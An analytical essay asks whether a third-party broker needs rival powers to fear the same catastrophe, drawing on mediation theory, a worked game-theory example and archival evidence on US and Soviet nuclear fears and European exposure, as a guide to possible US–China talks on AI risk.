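# Does a broker need both sides to fear the same catastrophe? European mediation in the Cold War and US–China talks on AI

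## What does it mean to say that a broker needs a shared fear?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that grew out of the Second World War and lasted until about 1990. The two countries competed for allies, territory and prestige, and both had nuclear weapons from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. At their height, the two arsenals held more than 60,000 nuclear weapons (Kissinger and Allison 2023, *The Path to AI Arms Control*). Henry Kissinger directed American foreign policy for much of the 1970s, and Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard.

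In Europe, the border between the two camps ran through the middle of Germany, with American, British and French troops to the west of it and Soviet troops to the east. Most western European states joined NATO, the American-led alliance, and most eastern ones belonged to the Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led counterpart. A few, including Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, stayed out of both. If the superpowers had gone to war, their armies would very probably have fought in Germany first.

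*China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a race between the United States and China to use artificial intelligence (AI) for military, intelligence and commercial purposes, and to win other countries as customers for their models. Jake Sullivan, who worked to keep the American lead as President Biden's national security adviser, also thinks both countries are threatened by terrorists who use AI to make new bioweapons, military systems that start a war by accident and, further ahead, a powerful system that pursues aims its makers never intended.

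According to a familiar argument about the Cold War, Europeans could mediate between Washington and Moscow because both superpowers feared nuclear war and Europe would have been its battlefield. If Washington and Beijing came to fear advanced AI in the same way, perhaps Europeans could mediate again.

### Four claims in one

The argument about Europe bundles together four claims, which can be true or false separately:

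1. Washington and Moscow feared the same event, a nuclear war that would ruin both of them.
2. That fear made them willing to accept go-betweens.
3. Living on the likely battlefield gave Europeans a motive to step in and a standing that others lacked.
4. Where two rivals have no such fear in common, a broker fails.

Two superpowers that feared nuclear war might have dealt directly with each other and ignored everyone else. Europeans might have had good reason to mediate and still not been welcome. Even if shared fear helped Europeans mediate between 1949 and 1990, that would not show that brokers fail when rivals lack a common fear, which is the claim that matters most for AI. If the superpowers feared nuclear war throughout, the Cold War contains no example of the fear being absent, only years in which it was stronger or weaker.

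A shared fear could be enough to start talks without being necessary for them. Thomas Greminger, executive director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that seeing the same threat "may be sufficient" to get rival powers talking. If a broker needs a shared fear, however, brokering cannot succeed without one. A brokered deal between rivals with no common fear would refute that claim, but it would be compatible with Greminger's view. Cases where both sides were afraid and talks never began would count only against Greminger's view.

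"Shared fear" here means that both rivals believe the same event could happen, would be disastrous for them, and would be less likely if the other side showed restraint. Two governments that each dread a surprise attack by the other fear different events, as do two governments that each dread losing the AI race. Greminger quotes Donald Trump telling reporters in July 2026 that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period". Fear of coming second gives both sides a reason to speed up.

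"Exposure" is how much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on a given country, whoever caused it. Unlike fear, exposure does not depend on what a government believes, so a country can be fully exposed to a danger that its government does not take seriously. A country can also be fully exposed without having any say in the decisions that cause the danger, which is roughly the position the argument assigns to Cold War Europe.

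### What brokers do, and why rivals let them

A broker is a third party that helps two rivals reach an understanding. In *International Mediation* (1985), the political scientists Zartman and Touval draw on eight case studies to divide the work into three roles. As a communicator, the mediator carries messages between parties who cannot talk directly without looking weak. As a formulator, it thinks up terms that neither side can propose because of what each has already said in public. Britain's Lord Carrington did this over Rhodesia, where one side wanted constitutional guarantees and the other a fair election, and the deal gave each what it asked for. As a manipulator, it uses its own power to reward one side or threatens to side with the other, as Kissinger did when he offered economic aid to the white Rhodesian settlers. Mediators can also guarantee the finished agreement, which for technology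 that is easy to hide might mean checking whether the parties comply.

Zartman and Touval argue that mediators step in to protect themselves from someone else's conflict or to gain influence, and that small and medium-sized states have few other ways to raise their standing. The motive of self-protection is strongest for a state likely to become the battlefield of a nuclear war. But the rivals must also accept the mediator, and on Zartman and Touval's account they do so because they expect an outcome they can live with, largely regardless of whether the mediator is impartial. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation after its 1965 war with India, although Moscow was India's friend, partly because that friendship could help Moscow win India's agreement. By that reasoning, Britain's NATO membership need not have put Moscow off, and Moscow would have cared more about whether London could win Washington's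 agreement.

Their account also gives a reason to doubt that exposure helps. Mediators usually want a settlement more than the parties do, and Zartman and Touval think this weakens the mediator, since both sides can see how badly it needs a success. A country that expects to be the battlefield would be especially eager for a settlement, so its exposure could make it a weaker mediator.

A mediator's leverage comes from the parties' own need for a way out, their sensitivity to the mediator shifting its weight between them, and their interest in side payments, which are benefits the mediator adds from outside the dispute. Zartman and Touval found that the parties' need matters most. A mediator can sharpen that need by persuasion but cannot create it from nothing. This is the best support for the idea that a broker needs a shared fear, because fear of catastrophe is one obvious source of such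 a need, and because a European state between two superpowers had little weight to shift and few side payments to offer.

None of the eight case studies has a smaller state mediating between two nuclear superpowers, though Zartman and Touval briefly mention that India tried in the 1950s and that Romania carried messages. It also matters whom one counts as a broker. Kriesberg (1991), in *Formal and Quasi Mediators in International Disputes*, separates mediation services from the person who provides them, using evidence from the US–Soviet conflict among others. His "quasi-mediators" mediate without the title and may belong to one of the adversaries. A British prime minister who coaxed an American president toward a treaty would fit that description better than that of a neutral go-between.

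### Does the theory of mediation require a catastrophe?

The closest scholarly equivalent to "a broker needs a shared fear" is Zartman's theory of ripeness, which concerns when rivals become willing to negotiate. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) argues that serious negotiation, with or without a mediator, begins only when the parties hold two perceptions. They must see themselves in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful to both. They must also believe that a negotiated way out exists and that the other side is willing to look for it. Even when both perceptions are present, negotiation may not begin.

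Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau with no end in sight and the catastrophe to a precipice, where things suddenly get worse. A disaster that looms, or one that the parties have just escaped, gives them a deadline, but he calls it a useful addition that the definition does not need. He also writes that the pain need not be equal on the two sides or have the same cause. Ripeness theory therefore requires both sides to hurt but not to fear the same thing, and citing it to support the claim about shared fear goes further than Zartman does.

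Zartman says South Africa's negotiations between 1990 and 1994 began because both sides saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties at the time. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that governments will act on AI before a disaster. But he concedes that ripeness is hard to achieve long before the pain arrives, which makes preventive diplomacy unpromising, and that ripening a conflict may mean making it worse first. Pain can also harden a party's resistance. And because ripeness depends on what the parties perceive, a danger that a government does not see cannot make a conflict ripe, however good the evidence looks to outsiders.

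Critics say Zartman's argument is circular because it calls a moment ripe if talks start and unripe if they don't. He answers that researchers should look for the pain independently, in what leaders say about costs and in the record of losses, before asking whether talks followed. Shared fear also needs independent evidence, because a historian who infers from a treaty that both signatories were afraid cannot then use that fear to explain the treaty.

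Fear alone may also not be enough to complete a negotiation. Zartman argues that negotiations driven only by the pain of deadlock tend to stay unstable, and that to finish them the parties need an attractive future, which he calls a "mutually enticing opportunity". He knows of few negotiations that began because of such an opportunity alone, without the pain.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Ripeness theory explains when rivals start to talk, but the broker's task then depends on the kind of problem they face. *Coordination and Collaboration* (Stein 1982) uses game theory to sort international agreements by the problem they solve. In a "dilemma of common aversions", the parties want different things but agree on at least one outcome to avoid. For example, when two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, each driver would like to go first, but neither wants a crash. Any clear rule about who yields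 solves the problem, and it needs no outside enforcement because a driver who breaks it risks an immediate crash. In a "dilemma of common interests", such as the prisoners' dilemma, each party does best by cheating while the others keep their word, but if all cheat, all end up worse off than if none had. An agreement must then define cheating and provide ways to detect it.

Stein put the SALT agreements, the US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles negotiated in the 1970s, among the dilemmas of common interests, because each side would have liked to arm while the other held back. Rivals who fear the same catastrophe may therefore need more than a coordinating rule like those used in traffic, even though their shared fear sounds like a common aversion. In *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), the book where he reprinted the article, Stein also questioned whether arms races fit the prisoners' dilemma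 at all, arguing that rivals who care about being ahead of each other are even harder to bring to an agreement.

### An invented example

A small calculation with made-up numbers helps show what fear contributes. Two powers each choose whether to restrain a dangerous technology or race ahead. A power that wins the race alone gains 10, and the other loses 10. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The chance of catastrophe is p if both race, half of p if only one does, and zero if neither does. Each power decides using its own estimate of p, which may differ from the other's.

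| Outcome for one power | Payoff | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 10 − 50p | −5 | 5 | 9 |
| It restrains alone | −10 − 50p | −25 | −15 | −11 |
| Both race | −100p | −30 | −10 | −2 |

Suppose first that both powers put p at 0.3. If the other side restrains, racing yields −5 and restraint 0. If the other side races, racing yields −30 and restraint −25. Restraint is better either way, so both restrain without needing a treaty. Stein calls this a no-conflict situation. A broker can reassure each side that the other sees things the same way, which may be useful between suspicious governments, but the outcome does not depend on it. This is awkward for the claim, since the broker matters least where the shared fear is strongest.

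Now suppose both sides put p at 0.1. Each still thinks catastrophe possible, disastrous and less likely if the other holds back, so they still share a fear by the definition above. But racing alone now yields 5, which beats 0, and if the other side races, joining in yields −10, which beats −15. Each therefore races whatever the other does, and both end at −10 when they could have had 0, which is the prisoners' dilemma. Carrying messages will not solve it, because each side would gain by promising restraint and then racing. A broker has to help with verification, for instance by supplying inspectors or monitoring equipment that both sides trust. The situation changes from one kind to the other at p = 0.2.

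The thresholds for racing alone and for joining a race are the same only because of the numbers chosen. If a race by both sides meant a loss of 150p for each instead of 100p, then for values of p between 0.1 and 0.2 each power would race if its rival held back, and back down if its rival raced. This is the game of chicken, and Zartman thinks a hurting stalemate makes rivals see their prisoners' dilemma as a game of chicken. Stein classes chicken as a common aversion that rivals can resolve either by agreeing on who yields or by both holding back under mutual assurances.

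In the last case one power puts p at 0.3 and the other at 0.02. The worried power restrains itself whatever its rival does. The unworried one races, gains 9 and leaves its rival at −25. Stein also describes outcomes that satisfy one party and leave the other aggrieved, and he expects no agreement in such cases because the satisfied party has no reason to bargain. But joint restraint would leave the unworried power only 9 worse off and the worried one 25 better off. If the worried power transfers something worth between 9 and 25 (money, technology, a concession in another dispute), both are better off by their own estimates. A broker can identify a suitable transfer and withhold it until the unworried power has demonstrably restrained itself. Without that condition the unworried power would take the transfer and race anyway, so verification is necessary here as well.

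If the unworried power's estimate is zero, meaning it has no fear at all, the price rises only from 9 to 10 and a deal is still possible. In this example, shared fear makes agreement easier, and at high levels nearly automatic, but it isn't required. The unworried side needs some reason to agree, which could be something other than fear.

The bargain works because the two sides differ. Zartman lists David Lax and James Sebenius among the theorists who look for the key to a settlement in its terms. Much of their account of negotiation rests on the idea that parties who value things differently, or expect different futures, can often trade on the difference. One way is to make a contract's terms depend on what happens. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* imagines a builder who promises to finish an extension in two months and a customer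 who doubts it. They need not settle who is right if the price depends on the completion date. Catastrophe is a poor trigger for such a clause, since nobody may be left to collect, but the terms could depend on earlier warning signs.

Deals that rest on differing forecasts have a weakness, though, which Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. When people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken, so they would want some single shared belief under which the trade makes sense for everyone. The side payment passes this test. At a payment of 17, for example, both powers gain if p is 0.2, because the racer gives up 0 and receives 17, and the other side pays 17 to avoid a loss of 20. Unlike a pure bet, the payment removes a danger to both sides.

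### What is missing from the example

The table leaves out the broker and its exposure to a catastrophe. Adding them slightly strengthens the claim about the battlefield. Suppose a third country takes no part in the race, would lose 100 in a catastrophe and puts p at 0.3. When one power races alone, this country expects to lose 15. It would therefore be willing to provide the 9 or so needed to secure the unworried power's restraint, alone if necessary. Exposure gives it a reason to offer resources as well as good offices, though it may not have anything a superpower wants.

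The outcome also depends heavily on the value of victory. If the unworried power valued victory at 30, racing alone would be worth 29 to it, more than the 25 that the worried power would give up to stop it, and a broker with nothing of its own to add would fail. Kissinger and Allison doubt that any great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. Verification is free and perfect in the example, but in practice, as Sullivan says, missiles and warheads have signatures that inspectors can detect and algorithms do not. The example also treats each power as a single decision-maker, although several competing companies drive American AI development, and it lets the powers choose only once. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without any inspector, but Stein thought that the conditions for this are rare between states, partly because so much is at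 stake if a state is cheated even once.

The least realistic assumption may be that everyone knows everyone's p. Governments argue internally about these estimates, and a broker or a group of scientists might change them, which could do more good than any payment. Rivals also have reasons to misreport them. A government that wants something in return for its restraint will play down its alarm, and one that wants the other side to slow down may exaggerate the danger. A leader's public statement of fear or calm is therefore weak evidence unless private records, or actions that require some sacrifice, support it.

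## Did Washington and Moscow fear the same catastrophe?

Leaders can hide or exaggerate their fear in public, so the best evidence is what advisers told them in secret and what they then said and did. Much of this evidence for Washington survives in documents from the time, while much of it for Moscow comes from retired officers who talked to an American interviewer as the Cold War ended, when their memories had faded and they had reputations to protect.

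### What American presidents learned

Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953 to 1961, had a secret panel of senior military and CIA officials estimate what a nuclear war would do to the United States. The National Security Council's *Report by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* defines the panel's task as judging how much "direct injury" the Soviet Union could inflict on the continental United States. According to Truthout's *briefing the president but keeping the public in the dark*, the panel prepared an estimate for the president every year from 1957 to 1963.

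Eisenhower had thought about the question before then. Hagerty's *Diary Entry by the President's Press Secretary* records that at the start of 1955 he asked his listeners to imagine New York or Detroit after an atomic bomb, with fire and police forces unable to cope with the panic. He concluded that the country needed disciplined reserve troops at home to restore order.

A year later Eisenhower sounded bleaker. In *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (1956), his entry for 23 January described a study of what an atomic war would do to the United States. In the first scenario, a surprise attack, the economy collapsed almost completely and about 65 percent of the population needed medical care, most of which would not exist. A month's warning made little difference. The Soviet Union would suffer roughly three times as much damage, but he still wrote of Americans digging themselves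 out of the ashes. The only way to reduce the losses was to strike first, which he dismissed as contrary to American traditions and practically impossible. At a later briefing, the panel's staff told him that the country's survival would be in doubt under any of the three attacks they had considered, though they conceded that estimates for three years ahead were speculative.

John F. Kennedy heard the panel's report on 20 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The scenario was a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963. Knuppel's *And We Call Ourselves the Human Race*, citing the declassified papers, puts the immediate American deaths at between 48 and 71 million. The country then had a little over 180 million people. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* quotes Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, calling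 the briefing "an awesome experience". Kennedy's remark to him, "And we call ourselves the human race", may have followed this meeting.

Officials could be horrified by the casualties and still believe in victory. The panel's early reports predicted that the United States would prevail, and only the final one described a "nuclear stalemate", as the National Security Archive notes. For that final report, officers gamed wars for every year from 1964 to 1968, some starting with an American pre-emptive attack and others with a Soviet one, according to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Presentation* to the president (1963).

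By August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, Kennedy had realised that even an American first strike could do little to limit Soviet retaliation. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), an essay on why the superpowers signed their arms treaties, compares this with Kennedy's remarks to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, in November 1962. Kennedy told Adenauer that Washington had got its way over Cuba because of its superior forces, and that the West needed to strengthen them. Anyone who knew only these remarks would conclude that Kennedy still expected superiority to protect his country.

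American officers meanwhile went on planning to strike first if they had to. The war plan SIOP-62, drawn up under Eisenhower, had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, and carrying it out would have produced more radiation than the limits set by the American chiefs of staff allowed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) add in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that successive versions kept an option to attack pre-emptively if intelligence showed that a Soviet strike was coming. Presidents who dreaded nuclear war still oversaw plans for fighting one, which matters for how to read the Soviet record.

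### What Soviet leaders said and feared

Soviet leaders, unlike American presidents, were constrained by a doctrine that history would end in the victory of socialism, which could not happen if a war destroyed everyone. Georgy Malenkov, who became premier after Stalin's death in 1953, ran into this problem when he said in a speech on 12 March 1954 that a new world war fought with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. His colleagues objected, and by late April he was saying that such a war would bring about the collapse of capitalism. At a party meeting in January 1955, his rival Nikita Khrushchev attacked him for the March speech, and Malenkov lost the premiership the following month.

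One speech cannot show what the rest of the leadership thought in private. But it shows that a Soviet politician could be punished for voicing this fear, so later boasts about surviving a nuclear war may reflect what officials felt safe saying more than what they believed.

Khrushchev soon adopted part of Malenkov's position. In 1956 he declared that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* attributes this change partly to Stalin's death and the arrival of the nuclear age. In January 1960, however, he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that his country would suffer heavy losses in a new war but survive, while capitalism would perish. Taken literally, this means he thought a nuclear war would be terrible for both sides but would destroy only the capitalist one.

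Most of the evidence on the leaders who followed him comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based largely on interviews with Soviet officers, planners and weapons designers. One of the most informative interviewees was General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its secret three-volume strategy manual.

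Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which the General Staff showed Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, what an American first strike would do. According to the staff's computer models, it would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 percent of industrial capacity and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. Radiation in the European part of the country would reach 3,000 roentgens, several times a lethal dose. The officers then gave Brezhnev a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether this was really just an exercise.

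The story rests on Danilevich's memory twenty years later. He had already told Hines in 1990 that Brezhnev would tremble when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons, but both accounts come from the same witness. Other testimony points the same way, though. Soviet participants in a 1994 conference, quoted by Burr and Savranskaya, said that Kosygin strongly opposed planning for pre-emption and even for launching missiles on warning of an attack, and refused to let anyone discuss the subject.

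Less encouragingly, Brezhnev's fear led him to avoid the problem. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions so much that he left them to his defence minister, who could set the size of the forces more or less as he pleased. In a later interview, Danilevich said that the political leaders took part in no further exercise involving nuclear weapons up to 1990. The officers buried the summary of the 1972 study because it would damage morale. In later models they made nuclear war look more bearable by reducing the predicted destruction, for example by assuming that a certain share of warheads would miss or fail to explode.

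Danilevich also thought that the leaders' fear was fairly new. Under Brezhnev there was "already a fear and an understanding", he said, but under Khrushchev nuclear use had been a real possibility. Danilevich held a middle rank in Khrushchev's time and was not a confidant, and his judgement is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's retreat over Cuba. If he was right, the fear became fully mutual only around 1970.

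In at least one case Soviet officers also used detail to frighten an ally. In the early 1980s Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, pressed Moscow to take a harder line against Washington, including possible nuclear strikes. The abstract danger of nuclear war had not restrained him, but his position changed considerably after the General Staff explained what the fallout from a Soviet strike on the United States would do to Cuba.

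### Did Moscow expect to win?

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, argued in 1977 that Americans were deceiving themselves about Soviet fear of nuclear war. His essay in *Commentary* was titled "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". The year before, he had led Team B, a group of outside experts whom the CIA allowed to reassess its secret intelligence. The group concluded that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. In a 1981 book that Burr and Savranskaya quote, Pipes wrote that Moscow did not expect "mutual suicide" and believed that the better-prepared country with the superior strategy "could win and emerge a viable society".

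If Pipes was right, Washington and Moscow did not share a fear in the sense that matters for a broker. Both would have thought a nuclear war possible, but only Washington would have thought it disastrous for itself.

His case drew on Soviet officers' writings about striking first and coming out ahead. It also drew on what the Soviet Union had built and stored, including large missiles that could threaten American missiles in their silos, shelters, and food stocks. Reason's *Soviet Realism* (1981), a review of a book that drew on Soviet military textbooks and the defence ministry's theoretical journal, went further and said that Moscow considered nuclear war inevitable. That is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's 1956 declaration. Still, the general picture lasted. As late as 1985, McConnell's *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development* called it a "widespread view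 in the West" that Soviet strategy still concentrated on fighting and winning an all-out nuclear war.

Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and historian who had been on the American team in the SALT talks, gave the best-known reply. He argued that the Soviet political leadership had renounced military superiority as a goal and regarded mutual deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate, as the best way to avert nuclear war. Others thought Pipes had conflated two questions, and that the Soviet Union did not want a nuclear war but prepared to fight one in case deterrence failed. American intelligence agencies also disagreed among themselves. According to their joint estimate of December 1976, Soviet military doctrine treated a nuclear war as winnable, but the State Department's analysts refused to describe winning or even surviving one as a Soviet aim.

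The interviews support much of Garthoff's argument about the leaders. In June 1968 Iurii Mozzhorin, head of the leading Soviet missile institute, presented calculations to the defence ministry's scientific council showing that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Grechko attended the meeting. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff in the 1980s, told Hines and colleagues that neither side would win and that by the early 1970s even the more conservative generals saw no real military use for nuclear weapons. According to Danilevich, the General Staff had firmly concluded by 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic in general and counterproductive on the battlefield.

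Pipes was partly right, however. Several interviewees admitted that the Soviet Union had sought superiority. Danilevich said that the General Staff had thought it could win by striking at the Americans and then using its general superiority, and that until about 1980 it had accepted that survival was possible. Burr and Savranskaya write that nobody in the leadership believed in survival, which simplifies what Danilevich told Hines. Danilevich also contradicted Akhromeev on whether nuclear weapons were useful. When Hines asked how the leadership had come to realise that they had no military utility, Danilevich answered that it never had. He said it had decided only that using them on a large scale was senseless, and that the General Staff went on looking for limited ways to use them.

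Danilevich and Akhromeev may have been recalling different people or years, or may have wanted to give an American interviewer different impressions. Hines and his co-authors warn that their subjects were often uncomfortable, that some interviews survive only as notes, and that colleagues were sometimes in the room. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not entirely satisfied with it, though his doubts seem to have concerned its claims about the power of the Soviet arms industry.

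The testimony fits together best if Pipes read the planners fairly well and the leaders badly. Planners have to assume that war has started and work out how to do least badly in it, so their plans will sound like confidence in victory. General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev, said that if Soviet intelligence detected NATO preparing to launch nuclear weapons, the army would want to strike first with its own. The American plan contained the same kind of option under Eisenhower and Kennedy, whom nobody suspects of wanting to use it, so plans for pre-emption don't prove that a government did not fear nuclear war.

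Military plans could still have determined what happened in a crisis. Officers prepared for a pre-emptive strike despite Kosygin's objections, and Brezhnev had stopped paying attention. Leaders' fear of nuclear war would have mattered less if warning of an attack had left them only minutes to overrule the plans.

The two governments also feared different events, because each feared an attack by the other. According to Burr and Savranskaya, virtually all the Soviet interviewees believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. They had seen satellite photographs of American missile silos that were close together and lightly protected, and reasoned that nobody would build such silos for missiles meant to survive an attack. The Americans had war-gamed a Soviet surprise attack. Both sides feared the same outcome, a war that neither country would survive in recognisable form, and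 this gave them a reason to negotiate. But the fear of being surprised gave them a reason to build more missiles and keep them ready to fire. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* reports that Soviet intelligence was under orders that year above all not to miss preparations for an American strike.

### Other fears behind the treaties

Danilevich attributed the treaties to fear. He told Hines and colleagues that the military had strongly opposed the agreements limiting strategic weapons because Moscow gave up two to four times as much as it gained, but that refusing would not have solved "the main problem". However, he was discussing SALT in the 1970s and the later START talks together, and he dated the General Staff's own change of mind to the 1980s, too late to explain an agreement signed in 1972.

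Cameron starts from a different puzzle. In 1985 Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained that arms control had gone wrong. He thought its purpose was strategic stability, a balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. Yet after the 1972 agreements both sides kept developing more accurate missiles with several warheads each, which made a first strike more tempting. Cameron explains this by arguing that the superpowers used arms control to prevent war more broadly, by containing three developments that threatened their joint dominance.

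One fear was that West Germany would get a bomb. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian on whose work Cameron draws, reads Khrushchev's demands in 1958 and 1961 that Western troops leave Berlin as an indirect warning about a nuclear-armed West Germany that might try to revise its borders. Many people at the time thought Khrushchev was testing American resolve. Rusk thought Moscow might treat a West German bomb as a reason for war. The test ban addressed this worry indirectly, since a country that may not test in the atmosphere will find it much harder to develop a first weapon. The ban came with an unwritten understanding that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone and Bonn would stay non-nuclear. Historians still dispute whether the West Germans wanted a bomb, but the fear required only that the two superpowers believe they might.

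Washington also feared the spread of nuclear weapons in general. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought that as many as seven countries besides West Germany could soon acquire them. American officials worried that a war between two such countries would force the United States either to join in and risk fighting the Soviet Union or to abandon commitments all over the world. Moscow shared the concern, and in 1966 both sides made concessions to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 possible. Washington gave up on a plan for a jointly crewed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. Moscow accepted West Germany's permanent place in NATO's nuclear consultations and stopped demanding an explicit ban on arrangements under which American allies trained to deliver American bombs.

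The last was a loss of authority at home and within each bloc. France and then West Germany pursued more independent policies toward the East, and Czechoslovakia tried to loosen Moscow's control until Soviet troops invaded in August 1968. In the United States, opposition to the Vietnam War turned into opposition to new weapons, and in 1969 the Senate approved Richard Nixon's missile defence programme by a single vote. By late 1970 he badly needed a diplomatic success. On Cameron's account, this need pushed him toward the 1972 agreements with Moscow more directly than any theory of stability. He kept developing new missiles and bombers after the agreements, partly to reassure allies and conservatives at home, which explains much of what puzzled Schelling.

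Some of these are better examples of shared fear than others. Washington and Moscow both feared a West German nuclear bomb and thought it could lead to war, and each could make such a bomb less likely through its own restraint. By the definition used here, this was a clearer case than nuclear war, because neither side suspected the other of wanting West Germany to have the bomb. The same is largely true of the spread of nuclear weapons. But the two sides feared different things when Washington worried about its authority over western Europe and Moscow about its authority over eastern Europe, and one side's trouble could please the other. Danilevich recalled that the Soviet military was extremely pleased to see the Americans tied down in Vietnam.

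Cameron's evidence is also stronger for Washington than for Moscow. He relies largely on American officials and on historians who have studied them, and he often describes Soviet anxieties as Americans came to understand them. Soviet motives could have been simpler. He cites the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks Moscow wanted the missile talks to turn its growing power into prestige. Fear of nuclear war still matters in Cameron's account, because a West German bomb was alarming chiefly as a likely cause of one. But in his account the wish to keep power explains much that this fear does not, such as why the superpowers agreed so readily on treaties that mostly restrained other countries.

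Many allied governments in both halves of Europe saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as two great powers protecting their position to everyone else's disadvantage, and West Germany did not ratify it until 1975. A European country could be a likely battlefield in the nuclear war that Washington and Moscow both feared, and also be one of the countries they suspected might seek nuclear weapons.

### China as the contrast

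Mao Zedong's China seems to have been a power that did not share the fear. At a conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, Mao said that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. He added that the population would recover in time. In July 1963, when Moscow, Washington and London agreed on the test ban, Beijing called it a fraud and demanded the destruction of all nuclear weapons instead.

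Mao's 1957 remark does not establish that Beijing rejected the treaty because it did not fear nuclear war. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, and sounding unimpressed by the bomb is a sensible way to resist threats for the leader of a country that cannot retaliate. The remark also reached a wide public largely through the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, in which each had an interest in presenting Mao's words in its own way.

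The test ban would also have hampered China's bomb programme. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called a Chinese bomb the greatest single threat to the status quo over the next few years. American officials considered destroying the programme by force but, Cameron records, decided against it. China therefore had reason to reject the treaty however much it feared nuclear war. France, which was building its own arsenal, also refused to sign, though it had not made light of nuclear war as Mao had. Neither country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades. A country's wish for its own bomb predicts these refusals better than its leader's remarks about surviving nuclear war.

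The Chinese bomb also worried both superpowers. After Beijing's first test in October 1964, American officials feared that India and others would follow. By the late 1960s Soviet planners were worried about China's army as well, and Danilevich remembered three General Staff exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. On the day of its first test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This suggests it was not indifferent to nuclear war, though a country with so few weapons gave up little by making the promise.

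## Did being the likely battlefield make Europeans into brokers?

Europeans had reason to fear a war between the superpowers, and from 1955 their governments had numerical estimates of the harm it would do to them.

### What Europeans knew

West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. The next month, airmen from eleven countries flew an exercise called Carte Blanche over western Europe to practise destroying enemy bases and communications with nuclear weapons. According to the German armed forces' *Air Defender 23 and its predecessors*, they flew 12,347 sorties, and real weapons would have reduced both German states to rubble. The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into How a Nuclear War* puts the number of mock weapons at 335, 268 of them in West Germany. *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German account of the movement against nuclear weapons, cites *Der Spiegel*'s lower figure of 171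 bombs on the country. Both accounts give 1.7 million dead, and the German one adds 3.5 million wounded.

The figures leaked, but the two accounts disagree about how the public reacted. The National Interest describes fright, outrage and growing opposition to nuclear weapons in the polls, while *Kampf dem Atomtod* finds astonishingly little response. Perhaps people told pollsters they were worried but did nothing about it. In September 1957 the Christian Democrats under Konrad Adenauer, who favoured equipping the army with nuclear-capable weapons, won an outright majority. The mass campaign came only in 1958, when parliament debated whether to adopt those weapons.

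British ministers had a worse, secret estimate. Over the winter of 1954–55 William Strath, who ran the government's war planning staff, worked out with a group of experts what would happen if the Soviet Union dropped ten hydrogen bombs of ten megatons each, mostly on cities. Hall (2026), in *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation*, quotes the result from the file as 12 million dead and four million seriously injured, nearly a third of the population. Fallout could reach virtually every part of the country. The government could not afford shelters for everyone, and Strath expected households in the worst areas to have to survive on their own. He thought it very doubtful that Britain could go on fighting. Brook (1955), in *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*, told ministers that the most senior officials of the departments concerned agreed with the substance of Strath's conclusions.

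These estimates are not clearly worse than those American presidents heard. The one Kennedy received in 1961 put immediate deaths at between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans, and Strath's put deaths at about a quarter of the British. In an all-out war, Europeans were about as exposed as Americans, though far fewer bombs could ruin one of their countries. The difference was that Europeans could also suffer such losses in a war that spared the United States and the Soviet Union.

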